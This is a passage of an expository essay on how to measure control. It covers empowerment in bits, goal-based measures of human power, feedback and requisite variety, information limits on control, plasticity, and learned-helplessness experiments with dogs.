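Suppose an agent has two levers, one to turn a lamp on and one to turn it off, and 10% of the time each lever has the other's effect. The calculation is the same as for the friend who is right about the coin 90% of the time, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the levers swap effects 25% of the time, it falls to 0.19 bits. At 50% it is zero, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever lever the agent pulls.

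The kind of failure matters as well as its frequency. Suppose that 10% of the time the levers trigger a warning buzzer and leave the lamp alone, instead of swapping effects. The success rate is still 90%, but empowerment is 0.90 bits instead of 0.53. The agent's choice doesn't affect the result when the buzzer sounds, but neither lever ever produces the other's effect.

For more complicated cases, researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving each action a probability, often the same for all. It then calculates how far each action's results differ from the average results of all the actions, and raises the probability of the actions whose results differ most. Repeating these steps brings the estimate closer to the true maximum. The calculation becomes very large for long sequences, since five actions give nearly ten million sequences of ten steps.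 *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) warns that in settings with many variables, researchers may have to settle for loose bounds, which are harder to interpret.

Once there is noise, bits no longer correspond to a number of things the agent can reliably do. At 0.53 bits per pull, someone using the levers to send a long message could, with a good error-correcting code, reliably send about 53 yes-or-no answers in 100 pulls. But someone who wants the lamp on tonight has a 90% chance of getting it.

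A large number of poor options can therefore outscore a small number of good ones. Suppose one agent can choose between two outcomes with certainty, which gives it 1 bit. Another has sixteen options, but each produces the intended outcome only half the time and otherwise produces one of the other fifteen at random. Its empowerment is

log₂ 16 − 1 − ½ log₂ 15 ≈ 1.05 bits

By this measure the second agent has slightly more influence. That is correct for an agent sending messages, but a surgeon with sixteen operations that each work half the time does not obviously have more control than one with two that always work. Empowerment combines the number of outcomes with their reliability in a fixed way, and someone who cares more about reliability has reason to weight them differently.

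### How far ahead, and through which sensors

The time horizon can change both the amount of empowerment and the comparison between agents. With a one-step horizon, an agent in a room with walls two steps away has as much empowerment as one in an open field. With a very long horizon, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure would no longer distinguish the centre from a dead end. Salge and colleagues use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for this situation, in which an agent can do everything everywhere and so no place is better than another.

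Some differences between agents appear only over several steps. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, simulated agents moving around a ring. In one version, the distance an agent moved depended on when it made the move, so going left then right could leave it somewhere different from going right then left. In the other, timing made no difference. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits in both versions, but over two steps it was 1.66 bits where timing mattered and 1.12 bits where it didn't.

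The choice of sensors has just as large an effect. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and gave the agent five steps. If the agent could push the box and see where it was, its empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits by blocking the agent's path, whether or not the agent could see it.

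Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defend the reliance on sensors in a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005). In their example, turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if we look only at which page is open, but a different result if we include what the reader feels. Letting the agent's own perceptions decide which results count as different gives a rule that applies to any creature. They accept that this rule leaves out influence the agent never perceives. For example, a person might be able to make a particular neuron in their brain fire, which a neurosurgeon could see but the person couldn't.

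That is reasonable for a measure meant to guide the agent's own behaviour, but less so for a measure of control. A woman who posts a cheque to a flood appeal may well control whether a family gets a tent, even if she never hears about it. An investigator can instead measure the information that reaches an outside record of events, as Tsiokos does with positions on the ring, but must then choose what the record includes. If it includes too much detail, every action looks different. For example, if the agent's sensor recorded all its past movements, every sequence of actions would count as a separate outcome, even if the agent had been walking into a wall.

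### True and believed effects

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. A passenger in a lift whose "close doors" button is disconnected may have high subjective empowerment over the doors but no objective empowerment.

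They illustrate the role of knowledge with a simulated agent in a small T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is trapped there. At the start, going left and going right both offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as the same action. The agent effectively has two options and 1 bit of empowerment. If it enters an arm, it has 0 bits, since nothing it does will change what it senses. If it visits the cue, each of its three actions has a different, predictable result, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

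The agent learns from the cue which action has which effect, but the cue doesn't move the cheese or the shock. A light switch with unknown wiring works the same way. If up means "on" on half of all days and "off" on the others, a person has 1 bit of empowerment over the light if they know which kind of day it is, and 0 bits if they don't.

Wilson and colleagues treat these scores as signs of low, intermediate and high agency. But an agent can go from 1 bit to 0 or 1.58 bits in a single move without any change in its abilities. Empowerment in one place is therefore a better measure of the agent's situation than of the agent. Comparing agents would require averaging over the situations each is likely to face, and choosing those situations raises the same problem Shepherd had in choosing his circumstances.

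They also distinguish potential empowerment, the usual kind, from actual empowerment, which takes into account what the agent wants. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball in many directions but is only going to shoot, so her potential empowerment is high and her actual empowerment is low. An agent that reliably prefers cheese would always have zero actual empowerment, because it would always choose cheese. Knowing exactly what one wants doesn't reduce one's control, so the potential version seems the right one here. Wilson and colleagues say they would ideally measure what an agent can actually do, but they have no working definition of it.

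### Mistaking a timetable for a choice

Mutual information between two variables doesn't show that one influences the other. If a child in the back of a car turns a toy steering wheel at every bend, the mutual information between the toy wheel and the car's direction is high, but the bends in the road explain both. Empowerment avoids this error only if its probabilities describe what happens when the agent's action is set independently of everything else. In this example, that would mean asking the child to turn the wheel at random and seeing whether the car followed.

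Tsiokos built two checks for false positives. The first is a system that keeps changing but has only one available action. Its empowerment was correctly 0 bits over one, two and three steps, because change without a choice of actions isn't control. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment was correctly 0 bits when the schedule was treated as part of the surroundings, but 1 bit when it was wrongly treated as the agent's action.

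These toy systems have predictable results, but they are useful because they show a mistake that the formula can't detect. Someone who enters a timetable as the agent's actions will get a precise but wrong answer, so the investigator has to know beforehand which variables the agent sets.

### Reachable states and the energy to reach them

Engineers had asked a similar question long before 2005. In control theory, the reachable set consists of all the states into which a system's inputs can steer it within a given time. A system is controllable, in the sense Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other in a finite time. (Psychologists use "controllability" differently, for how far outcomes in a situation depend on what one does.)

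Controllability in Kalman's sense is a yes-or-no property, which can be misleading. Suppose a raft has a strong motor for moving east and west and a weak one for moving north and south. One unit of thrust for one second moves it a metre east but only ten centimetres north. The raft is controllable because it can get anywhere with enough thrust. But if energy is the square of the thrust multiplied by the time, moving a metre in one second takes 1 unit of energy going east and 100 going north. With 1 unit of energy, the raft can reach only points within an ellipse two metres long and twenty centimetres wide in that second.

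Reaching a state takes less energy when more time is available. If the raft takes ten seconds to move one metre east, it needs only a tenth of the thrust, and the energy falls from 1 unit to 0.1. For any system whose states depend linearly on its inputs, the least energy needed to reach a state *x* from rest at the origin is *x*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*x*. The matrix *W*, the controllability Gramian, adds up how strongly the inputs can push the system in each direction over the available time.

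Measuring the energy an agent uses adds information that a count of reachable outcomes leaves out. A similar measure could reflect the effort of holding back a tic. But nobody has a unit for that effort, whereas an engineer can read the raft's energy use off a meter.

Empowerment can also take account of limited energy. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates it for approximately linear systems with noisy sensors and limited power. The calculation divides the power among the directions in which the agent can push, giving more to those where a push has a clearer effect. Suppose the raft can use an average of 1 unit of energy in one second, and measurements of its position are typically off by ten centimetres. The best division gives 99.5% of the energy to the east–west motor, and empowerment is about 3.3 bits, or roughly ten distinguishable positions.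 Almost all of this empowerment comes from movement east or west, which doesn't help an agent that wants to reach the north bank.

### Which goals can a person attain?

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment leaves goals out altogether. They propose a measure of human power that starts from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal *g*, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

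power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

If she can choose among *k* goals and be certain of attaining whichever she picks, her power is log₂ *k*, the same as noiseless empowerment with *k* outcomes. Goals she could never attain add nothing. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms, one of which requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a goal she would attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. Four such goals therefore give her the same power as a single certain goal, which is zero because she has nothing to choose between.

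Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for mistakes in choosing. Suppose a diner picks the dish she wants 95% of the time when the menu has two dishes, but less often as the menu grows, and only 17% of the time when it has a hundred. Empowerment doesn't account for these mistakes, so it would keep rising with the number of dishes, reaching 6.64 bits at a hundred. On their measure, with ζ set to 2 and their standard model of imperfect choice, her power is 0.86 bits with two dishes, peaks at about 2.4 bits with nineteen, and falls to 1.5 bits with a hundred.

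Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which the two approaches diverge widely. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls work. In one setting, seven switches respond to her but every goal is blocked. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the other setting, the switches are dead but she can attain any of the four goals with certainty. That allows only 13 distinguishable histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise her empowerment would therefore choose the first setting, where she can't attain any of her goals.

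A defender of empowerment could reply that the calculation used the wrong sensors. If nobody cares about the switches, we should measure only the information that reaches things people do care about. Wilson and colleagues similarly suggest calculating empowerment only over observations the agent has preferences about. This would solve the switchboard problem, but the measure would then depend on the agent's preferences, and empowerment was meant to be defined without them.

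Suppose the tap marked "hot" runs cold and the one marked "cold" runs hot, and a guest believes the labels. She has 1 bit of empowerment over the temperature, whether it is calculated from the true effects of her actions or from the effects she believes they have. Neither figure reflects the fact that she gets cold water every time she wants hot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, swapping which result goes with which goal leaves the information between goals and results unchanged, but can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. In their example, the chance falls from 90% to zero while the information stays at 0.9 bits.

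If control is the power to make what happens match one's aims, the guest lacks control over the temperature until she discovers the mistake. Empowerment measures something she needs for control, since no amount of learning would help if both taps ran cold, but that isn't enough by itself. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the right result for the guest because it is based on what would happen if she pursued each goal in the way she actually would.

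Even when no one has blocked a goal or swapped a label, the measures often rank different situations highest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. In only 57.8% of these environments, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state where a person's behaviour would reveal most about her goal.

The goal-based measure also has difficulties, because it needs a model of how people behave when they want something and a list of what they might want. If the list includes "drink tea from the red mug" and "drink tea from the blue mug" as separate goals, a person with two mugs has one more bit of power than a person with one. This is the same problem as in the example of Piotr's bread, and economists have been arguing about it since 1990.

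### Bad options and near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare sets of options by how much freedom they offer. They started from three conditions that seem uncontroversial. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more. They proved that anyone who accepts all three, and whose comparisons are consistent, must rank sets only by the number of options they contain.

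The proof for small sets is short. A train alone and a red car alone offer equal freedom. Adding a blue car to each keeps them equal, so a train and a blue car offer as much freedom as a red car and a blue car. Repeating this step with other options shows that all pairs offer equal freedom. A train and a red car offer more than a train alone, so adding a bicycle to each shows that a train, a red car and a bicycle offer more than a train and a bicycle. Any three options therefore offer more than any two, and the same argument extends to larger sets.

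The result about the cars is hard to accept, because someone who can take either a train or a car seems to have more choice than someone who can take a car in either of two colours. The result follows from the condition about adding an option, which applies whether or not the new option resembles those already there. Adding a blue car increases a person's choice much more if they could previously take only a train than if they could take only a red car.

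Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, offer a partial remedy. They define a person's menu as the set of outcomes she could bring about by having different preferences, with everyone else's held fixed. This is close to content sensitivity. A voter's menu is {Yes, No} if her vote would break a tie, and contains only one outcome if her vote makes no difference. Two outcomes count as one if she would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might have. This removes pure duplicates, but the two cars stay separate as long as she could conceivably care about colour, and the method gives them no less weight than a train and a car.

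Empowerment handles similarity better in one respect. If sensors or actions are noisy, similar outcomes are harder to distinguish, so they contribute less than very different ones. But similarity here depends on sensor readings, which may not reflect how much a difference matters. A camera's images of a red car and a blue car differ far more than its images of a safe car and one with failing brakes.

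Amartya Sen's main objection to counting options is that it ignores their value. It implies that a person choosing among three things she finds bad, awful and gruesome has as much freedom as one choosing among three she finds good, excellent and superb. Sen thinks this is absurd and that no sensible measure of freedom can ignore what people have reason to prefer. He even rejects the condition that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because being made to do what one would have chosen anyway is different from being made to do something one hates.

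One reply is to stop counting and compare only sets where one contains the other. If Maria can do everything Tom can do and more, she has at least as many options however we count them. Basteck and Lojkine show that, in a large class of cases, such comparisons also reflect worth. They consider rules for collective decisions under which nobody gains by misreporting what she wants. If any outcome could be somebody's favourite, one rule always gives a person a menu that includes everything on her menu under another rule if and only if it always gives her an outcome she likes at least as much. But comparing only sets where one contains the other leaves most pairs unranked, as the cautious rule did with Marta and Piotr.

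Another reply is to weight the options. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could replace their plain sum over goals with an average that gives more weight to goals a person is more likely to have. Three gruesome options would then count for almost nothing, because almost nobody wants them. But people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. If a woman has given up wanting to leave her village because she can't, her inability to leave would hardly count as a loss in a measure weighted by her present wishes. Weighting by what people in general might want avoids this problem, but may miss what matters to her.

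One can also accept Sen's point about freedom but deny that it applies to control. A prisoner who may choose any of forty last meals has 5.3 bits of influence over his dinner and none over whether he dies the next morning. He has real control, but over something that hardly matters to him. On this view, the count is accurate as long as we state what the control is over, and the mistake is to treat it as a total for the person. That seems right about measurement, but it means we can't use the number of bits alone to decide whose lack of control most needs putting right, because we also have to judge which outcomes matter.

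## How much control does responding to feedback add?

The empowerment calculations above were for an agent that chooses its whole sequence of actions before taking the first. Most agents instead adjust what they do next using feedback, which is information about the results so far. Engineers call acting without feedback open-loop control and acting with it closed-loop control.

Suppose a woman walks 100 paces towards a gate, and each pace carries her about 5 centimetres to one side or the other at random. If she shuts her eyes, the errors accumulate and she typically ends up about 50 centimetres off. If she keeps them open and aims each pace to cancel the error she can see, she ends up only about 5 centimetres off, because only the last pace's error is left uncorrected. Feedback makes her ten times as accurate, although no single pace has become more accurate.

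### Ten degrees of cold

In simple proportional control, the size of the correction is proportional to the error that remains. Suppose a cold spell would lower a room's temperature by 10 degrees if the heater did nothing about it. The heater supplies 4 degrees of extra warmth for each degree the room is below its target. The room then settles 2 degrees below the target, because an error of 2 produces 8 degrees of warming, and 10 − 8 leaves 2. The number 4 is the loop gain. If *d* is the shift the disturbance would cause and *G* is the loop gain, the error *e* satisfies *e* = *d* − *Ge*, so

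*e* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

At a gain of 9, the room settles only 1 degree below the target. The error never reaches zero, because with no error the heater would supply no extra warmth. A more elaborate controller keeps raising the heat while any error remains. It can eventually remove a steady error, but only after the room has been below the target for a while.

Someone who knew about the cold spell in advance could turn up the heater enough to add 10 degrees, and the room would stay on target. But if the heater had lost half its power, this fixed plan would leave the room 5 degrees too cold. With feedback, the same fault would cut the loop's gain from 9 to 4.5, and the room would be only 1.8 degrees too cold. If the heater had full power but the cold spell never came, the plan would overheat the room by 10 degrees, while the feedback loop would do nothing. So feedback mainly adds robustness,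 and it protects against disturbances that nobody predicted.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) compares responding to a threat with responding to its effects. A mouse that sees a cat can reach its hole before the cat strikes. A heated water bath can't warm up in advance when someone approaches with a cold flask, and responds only once the water starts to cool. The human body has regulators of the same kind as the water bath. People who move to high altitude develop more red blood cells in response to the lack of oxygen in their tissues, rather than to the move itself.

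### Corrections that arrive late

A higher gain means a smaller error, but too high a gain causes overshoot when feedback is delayed. In a shower with a long pipe, you turn the tap a long way because the water is cold. Nothing happens at first, so you turn it further, and then the water scalds you.

Suppose the heater can also cool, and each correction takes full effect one minute after the thermometer reading it is based on. With a gain of 4, a room 10 degrees too cold gets 40 degrees of warming, which makes it 30 degrees too hot. It then gets 120 degrees of cooling instead of the warming, which makes it 130 degrees too cold. In this extreme case, any gain above 1 makes the swings grow.

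Real rooms change temperature gradually, which leaves more time for corrections. The table is for a room whose temperature completes about 63% of any change in ten minutes and whose heater responds to old readings.

| Age of the reading | Highest gain before the swings grow | Smallest lasting error after a 10-degree disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16.3 | 0.6 degrees |
| 2 minutes | 8.5 | 1.1 degrees |
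| 5 minutes | 3.8 | 2.1 degrees |

A two-minute delay therefore rules out the gain of 9 in the earlier example, and a five-minute delay rules out even the gain of 4. In practice the gain has to be lower still, because near these limits the temperature swings for a long time before it settles.

A controller that predicts the effects of corrections already under way can do better, but some limits remain. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that, in many feedback systems, suppressing some disturbances more strongly makes others worse. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes similar limits, found later, that apply to every stabilising controller relying only on past information, including controllers that learn.

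### Eight disturbances and four responses

An agent also needs enough different responses. Suppose a prankster leaves a dial numbered 0 to 7 in any position, and a caretaker wants it back at 0. The caretaker can turn it forward by 0, 2, 4 or 6 clicks. He can reach 0 from any even position, but from an odd position he can reach only odd numbers, so the best he can do is finish at 1 every time. His four responses therefore reduce eight possible disturbances to two outcomes.

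No other set of four turns would do better. Each turn brings only one starting position to 0, so four turns can bring at most four there, and the other four must end somewhere else. Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. The dial has 3 bits of disturbance and the caretaker has 2 bits of response, which leaves at least 1 bit of variation in the outcome.

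The law assumes that, under any single response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. If the dial had a stop at 0, one hard turn backwards would bring it there from anywhere, and the caretaker would need only one response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement. It usually finds food and escapes poisons, although its surroundings vary in far more than two ways.

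The assumption matters for Ashby's argument that Hitler, who was commonly said to have total control over Germany, had only one man's power to regulate it. Ashby's conclusion is doubtful, because a dictator's orders can work like the stop on the dial. A curfew empties the streets whatever people had planned for the evening, so a single order can remove a great deal of variety.

Cancelling disturbances also makes an agent more content-sensitive. A caretaker who can make all eight turns could bring the dial to 0 from any position, or to 3 or 5 if asked. But if he turned the dial without looking, he would have the same eight turns available and no influence over where it ended up.

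### What a measurement is worth

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much looking can help. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000), they proved that feedback can add at most as many bits of control as the agent has measured:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(*X*;*C*)

Here ΔH_closed is the uncertainty (entropy) about a system that an agent removes with feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without feedback. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state, *X*, and the controller's state, *C*, which depends on what the controller has measured.

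Suppose a woman on holiday has a phone button that toggles a lamp at home. She wants the lamp off but has forgotten whether she left it on, so the chances are even. Pressing the button blindly leaves them even. If a camera shows her the lamp, she learns one bit and can remove the whole bit of uncertainty by pressing only if the lamp is on. With a separate "off" button she wouldn't need the camera, for the same reason that a dial with a stop needs only one response.

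Now suppose the camera shows the wrong state 10% of the time. If she trusts it, the lamp ends up off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. She has removed 0.53 of the original 1 bit, which is exactly the amount of information she got from the camera, so nobody could remove more uncertainty with that camera and that button. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* works through the same case with an abstract bit.

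A controller can easily get less out of a measurement than the theorem allows. Suppose a room is typically 2 degrees away from its target, and the thermometer is also typically wrong by 2 degrees. If the heating corrects for the full reading, it replaces the room's error with the thermometer's, so the room is still typically 2 degrees off. If it corrects for half the reading, the typical error falls to 1.4 degrees. When both errors follow a bell curve, the thermometer supplies half a bit of information, which the full correction wastes and the half correction uses completely. Noise, like delay, is therefore a reason to respond less strongly.

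Some tasks require constant measurement. When someone balances a broom on her palm, any small lean grows. If the lean doubles every half-second, she has to gather at least one bit of information every half-second to stop her uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated control of a chaotic system, in which small differences also grow. In one setting, these differences grew by about 50% at each step, so holding the system within a given range required measurements at least 1.5 times as fine as that range. The simulated controller came close to this limit when its sensor only rounded the true value, but fell well short when the sensor had random noise.

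Like empowerment in the case of the mislabelled taps, this measure does not reflect whether people get what they want. If the camera always showed the opposite of the truth and the woman believed it, she would remove the whole bit of uncertainty but leave the lamp on every time. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting uncertainty as a prerequisite for control and acknowledge that control takes more than that.

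### Disturb it and see

So far we have known what each agent was trying to do, but an observer often has to work out from someone's behaviour whether they are controlling anything and, if so, what. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, proposed a test. On his theory, people act to keep certain things they perceive close to the values they want. To test whether someone is controlling a variable, we work out how far a disturbance would move it if they did nothing, then apply the disturbance gently and see whether their behaviour cancels it.

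In a well-known demonstration, two identical rubber bands are knotted together, and a woman holds one end while a man holds the other. Without telling him, she decides to keep the knot above a dot on the table, so whenever he pulls, she pulls back. If she held still, a pull of 10 centimetres would move the knot 5 centimetres. If it moves only half a centimetre, she has cancelled nine tenths of the disturbance, as a feedback loop with a gain of 9 would. Comparing the two distances therefore measures how strongly she controls the knot, as well as showing that she controls it.

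The researcher also has to check that the participant's hand is cancelling the disturbance, and that it stops doing so when she can't see the knot, because a knot nailed to the table would hardly move either. Nudging the wheel would make it easy to tell Frankfurt's coasting driver from a sleeping driver in the same car. But a driver who doesn't mind drifting a few centimetres may ignore a gentle nudge, so her failure to correct it doesn't show that she couldn't have.

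An observer who doesn't disturb anything can badly misjudge how much control there is, because good control hides the link between a disturbance and its result. Suppose changes in the weather would typically shift a room's temperature by 5 degrees, and the observer's thermometer is typically off by 1 degree. Without heating, the weather explains 96% of the variance in the observer's readings. If the heating has a loop gain of 9, the weather explains 20%, and with a gain of 49 it explains only 1%. The heater works hardest on the coldest days, yet the room is about as warm as on other days. Someone who knew nothing about heaters might conclude from these records that neither the weather nor the heating affects the room.

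The heating system has a similar problem. It responds to the cold only through the room's temperature, so the steadier it keeps that temperature, the less information it gets about the cold. Ashby concluded that a regulator that works only from errors can't be perfect, because it has to let small errors through in order to prevent large ones.

### Information in both directions

Feedback also complicates empowerment because mutual information doesn't show which variable influences the other, as with the toy steering wheel. If a child calls out the results of ten coin tosses, the tosses and the calls share 10 bits of information, although the calls don't affect the tosses.

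Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions of influence. For a series of actions *A* and observations *O*, it is

I(*A*→*O*) = Σ I(*A*₁…*A*ᵢ ; *O*ᵢ | *O*₁…*O*ᵢ₋₁)

At each step, we measure how much information the actions so far provide about the new observation, beyond what earlier observations provided. The child's calls don't help predict the next toss, so the directed information from calls to tosses is zero, and all 10 bits go from tosses to calls. In general, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information.

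Philippe Capdepuy used this idea in 2011 to extend empowerment to agents that use feedback, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. We consider every way the agent could respond to what it observes, not only sequences of actions chosen in advance. We then find the largest amount of directed information that could flow from its actions to its observations.

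Responding to feedback can add a lot of control. Suppose a lamp has two pairs of switches, and each morning a sign shows which pair is connected. One switch in the connected pair turns the lamp on and the other turns it off. Pressing a disconnected switch turns the lamp on or off at random. A woman can press one switch a day. If she has to choose it before seeing the sign, she gets the result she wants three quarters of the time, which gives her 0.19 bits of empowerment. If she can read the sign first, she has 1 bit.

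Plasticity is Abel and colleagues' term for the flow in the opposite direction. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. A clockwork toy that always performs the same routine has no plasticity, and neither does an agent whose actions depend only on how much time has passed.

They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. The result is easiest to see when the environment is another person. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, any influence Alice's bets have on Bob's play counts as both her empowerment and his plasticity. Having more chips lets her make more bets, which gives her more ways to influence him.

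The two quantities can be in tension because, over the same period, their sum can't exceed the number of bits that the agent's actions could carry or the number that its observations could carry, whichever is smaller. A lamp that is either on or off carries at most one bit per look. If an agent's levers control the lamp perfectly, the agent already knows what it will see, so it learns nothing by looking. If the levers have the wrong effect 10% of the time, the agent's choices account for 0.53 bits of what it sees, and at most 0.47 bits are left to influence what it does next.

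Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension between learning and control with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

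This limit is compatible with the idea that feedback improves control, as the woman with four switches shows. Her choice of switch carries 2 bits. The sign determines which pair she uses, which is 1 bit of plasticity, and she decides whether the lamp goes on or off, which is 1 bit of empowerment. The total is as high as the limit allows, and she couldn't have the full bit of empowerment without the plasticity. An agent can also spend some periods mainly learning and others mainly acting, but it can't use the same bit for both plasticity and empowerment.

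Abel and colleagues point out that if an agent's actions completely determine what it will observe, its plasticity is zero, whatever the agent is like. A woman who drives the same road every day, in a world where nothing else ever varies, would have no plasticity at the wheel even though she steers by sight. The definition can also be applied to a set of possible environments instead of a single one, so we can include roads where unpredictable things happen. But then somebody has to choose the set, as with Shepherd's success rates.

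*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding the behaviour that maximises plasticity. In a simulated world with two states and two actions, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, an agent had to choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random place. It headed for the random room because there was more to respond to there.

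Lucas and Precup got a zero in the tiny world because their agent had one fixed response to each situation, so its actions added nothing to what its observations already revealed. They measured the information that the agent's actual behaviour carried, not the most that its actions could have carried. An excellent heating system with a fixed response to each temperature would also score zero. The agent's choice of the random room is better evidence of a real conflict, since it gave up a place where its actions would have worked.

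### The frog and the backwards heater

A feedback loop like the one that keeps a room's temperature steady would be useless to Kelley's frog, because once its tongue is moving, the strike ends before a correction can arrive.

The frog still depends on information, since it has to see where the fly is before it strikes. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms this is closed-loop control, because their theorem covers a single measurement followed by a single action. The result of Powers's test would depend on when the researcher moved the fly. If she moved it just before the strike, the tongue would go to the new place, but if she moved it during the strike, the tongue would miss. Counting how often the frog catches flies in different positions would be a better measure of its control. The same is true of a darts player, who can't steer the dart after letting go.

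A weathervane is the reverse of the frog. Its direction closely follows the wind, but it has no effect on the wind. If we count its direction as an action, it has high plasticity and no empowerment. *Artificial Agency Program* warns that high plasticity can reflect mere reaction as well as learning, and proposes also measuring how much the agent itself changes. That would help separate agents that learn from those that only react, but neither measure shows whether the response benefits the agent.

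Suppose an installer wires a heater backwards, so that it removes half a degree of warmth for each degree the room is below its target. The loop gain is −0.5, and a cold spell that would otherwise lower the temperature by 10 degrees lowers it by 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20. If the heater were wired correctly, with a gain of 0.5, the temperature would drop by only 6.7 degrees. For any given set of thermometer readings, the heater's output carries the same amount of information about them whichever way it is wired.

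## How do experiments measure control, and does felt control track it?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide how much control a person or an animal has over a light, a noise or a shock. The simplest way to put a number on that control is contingency, which is the probability of an outcome given an action minus its probability without the action:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

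Suppose a light comes on 80% of the time when someone presses a button and 20% of the time when nobody does. The contingency is the difference, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the light comes on 80% of the time either way, the contingency is zero and pressing the button makes no difference. Someone who presses at every opportunity will see the same thing in both cases, so she has to leave the button alone now and then to find out whether it works.

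A negative contingency offers as much control as a positive one. If pressing a button makes a light less likely to come on, a person who wants the light can choose not to press. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) therefore count an outcome as uncontrollable only when, for every available action, the outcome is equally likely with or without that action.

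As with empowerment, the probabilities must also describe what happens when the agent sets the action independently of everything else. *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who doesn't control the rain no matter how often she predicts it correctly.

The contingency for one movement may not be a good measure of control over a larger aim. Mancinelli, Roiser and Dayan (2021), in *Internality and the internalisation of failure*, had people steer a vehicle to a goal on a screen within 14 seconds. Each key press moved the vehicle in the chosen direction with probability γ (gamma), and otherwise in one of the four directions at random. When γ was 0.6, pressing "up" moved the vehicle up 70% of the time and pressing any other key moved it up 10% of the time, so the contingency was also 0.6. But the chance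 of reaching the goal also depended on how far away it was and how many presses per second the game registered. A vehicle with a lower γ could be the better choice if it started close enough to the goal.

### Dogs that could stop the shock

Animals that can stop a shock usually receive less of it, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of control is itself harmful. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, avoided this problem with a yoked design, in which one animal's behaviour determines the shocks that another receives. Both animals get the same amount of shock, but only the first can control it.

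The experimenters strapped each of sixteen dogs into a hammock and gave it 64 shocks to the hind feet. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight, the yoked dogs, received shocks that matched the first group's average durations. Pressing the panel had no effect on their shocks, and most of them stopped pressing it after about 30. Another eight dogs received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put each of the 24 dogs in a box divided by a barrier. The lights went out, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock that the dog could escape by jumping over the barrier.

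In ten trials, the yoked dogs failed to escape 7.25 times on average. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks failed 2.63 times, and the untreated dogs 2.25 times. Shock alone couldn't explain the difference, because the dogs with control had received just as much.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when a shock ended. This would have given them less reason to try in the box and made it harder for them to learn from success. Some dogs did jump the barrier and escape the shock, but then went back to enduring the next one. The effect became known as learned helplessness. In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box didn't become helpless after inescapable shocks in the hammock.

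### What did the animals learn?

Maier and Seligman now think they had the explanation backwards. On the account they give with Baratta, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, which produces it by strongly activating brainstem cells that release serotonin. An animal that can stop the shock learns that it has control, and this learning engages part of the prefrontal cortex, which quiets those cells.

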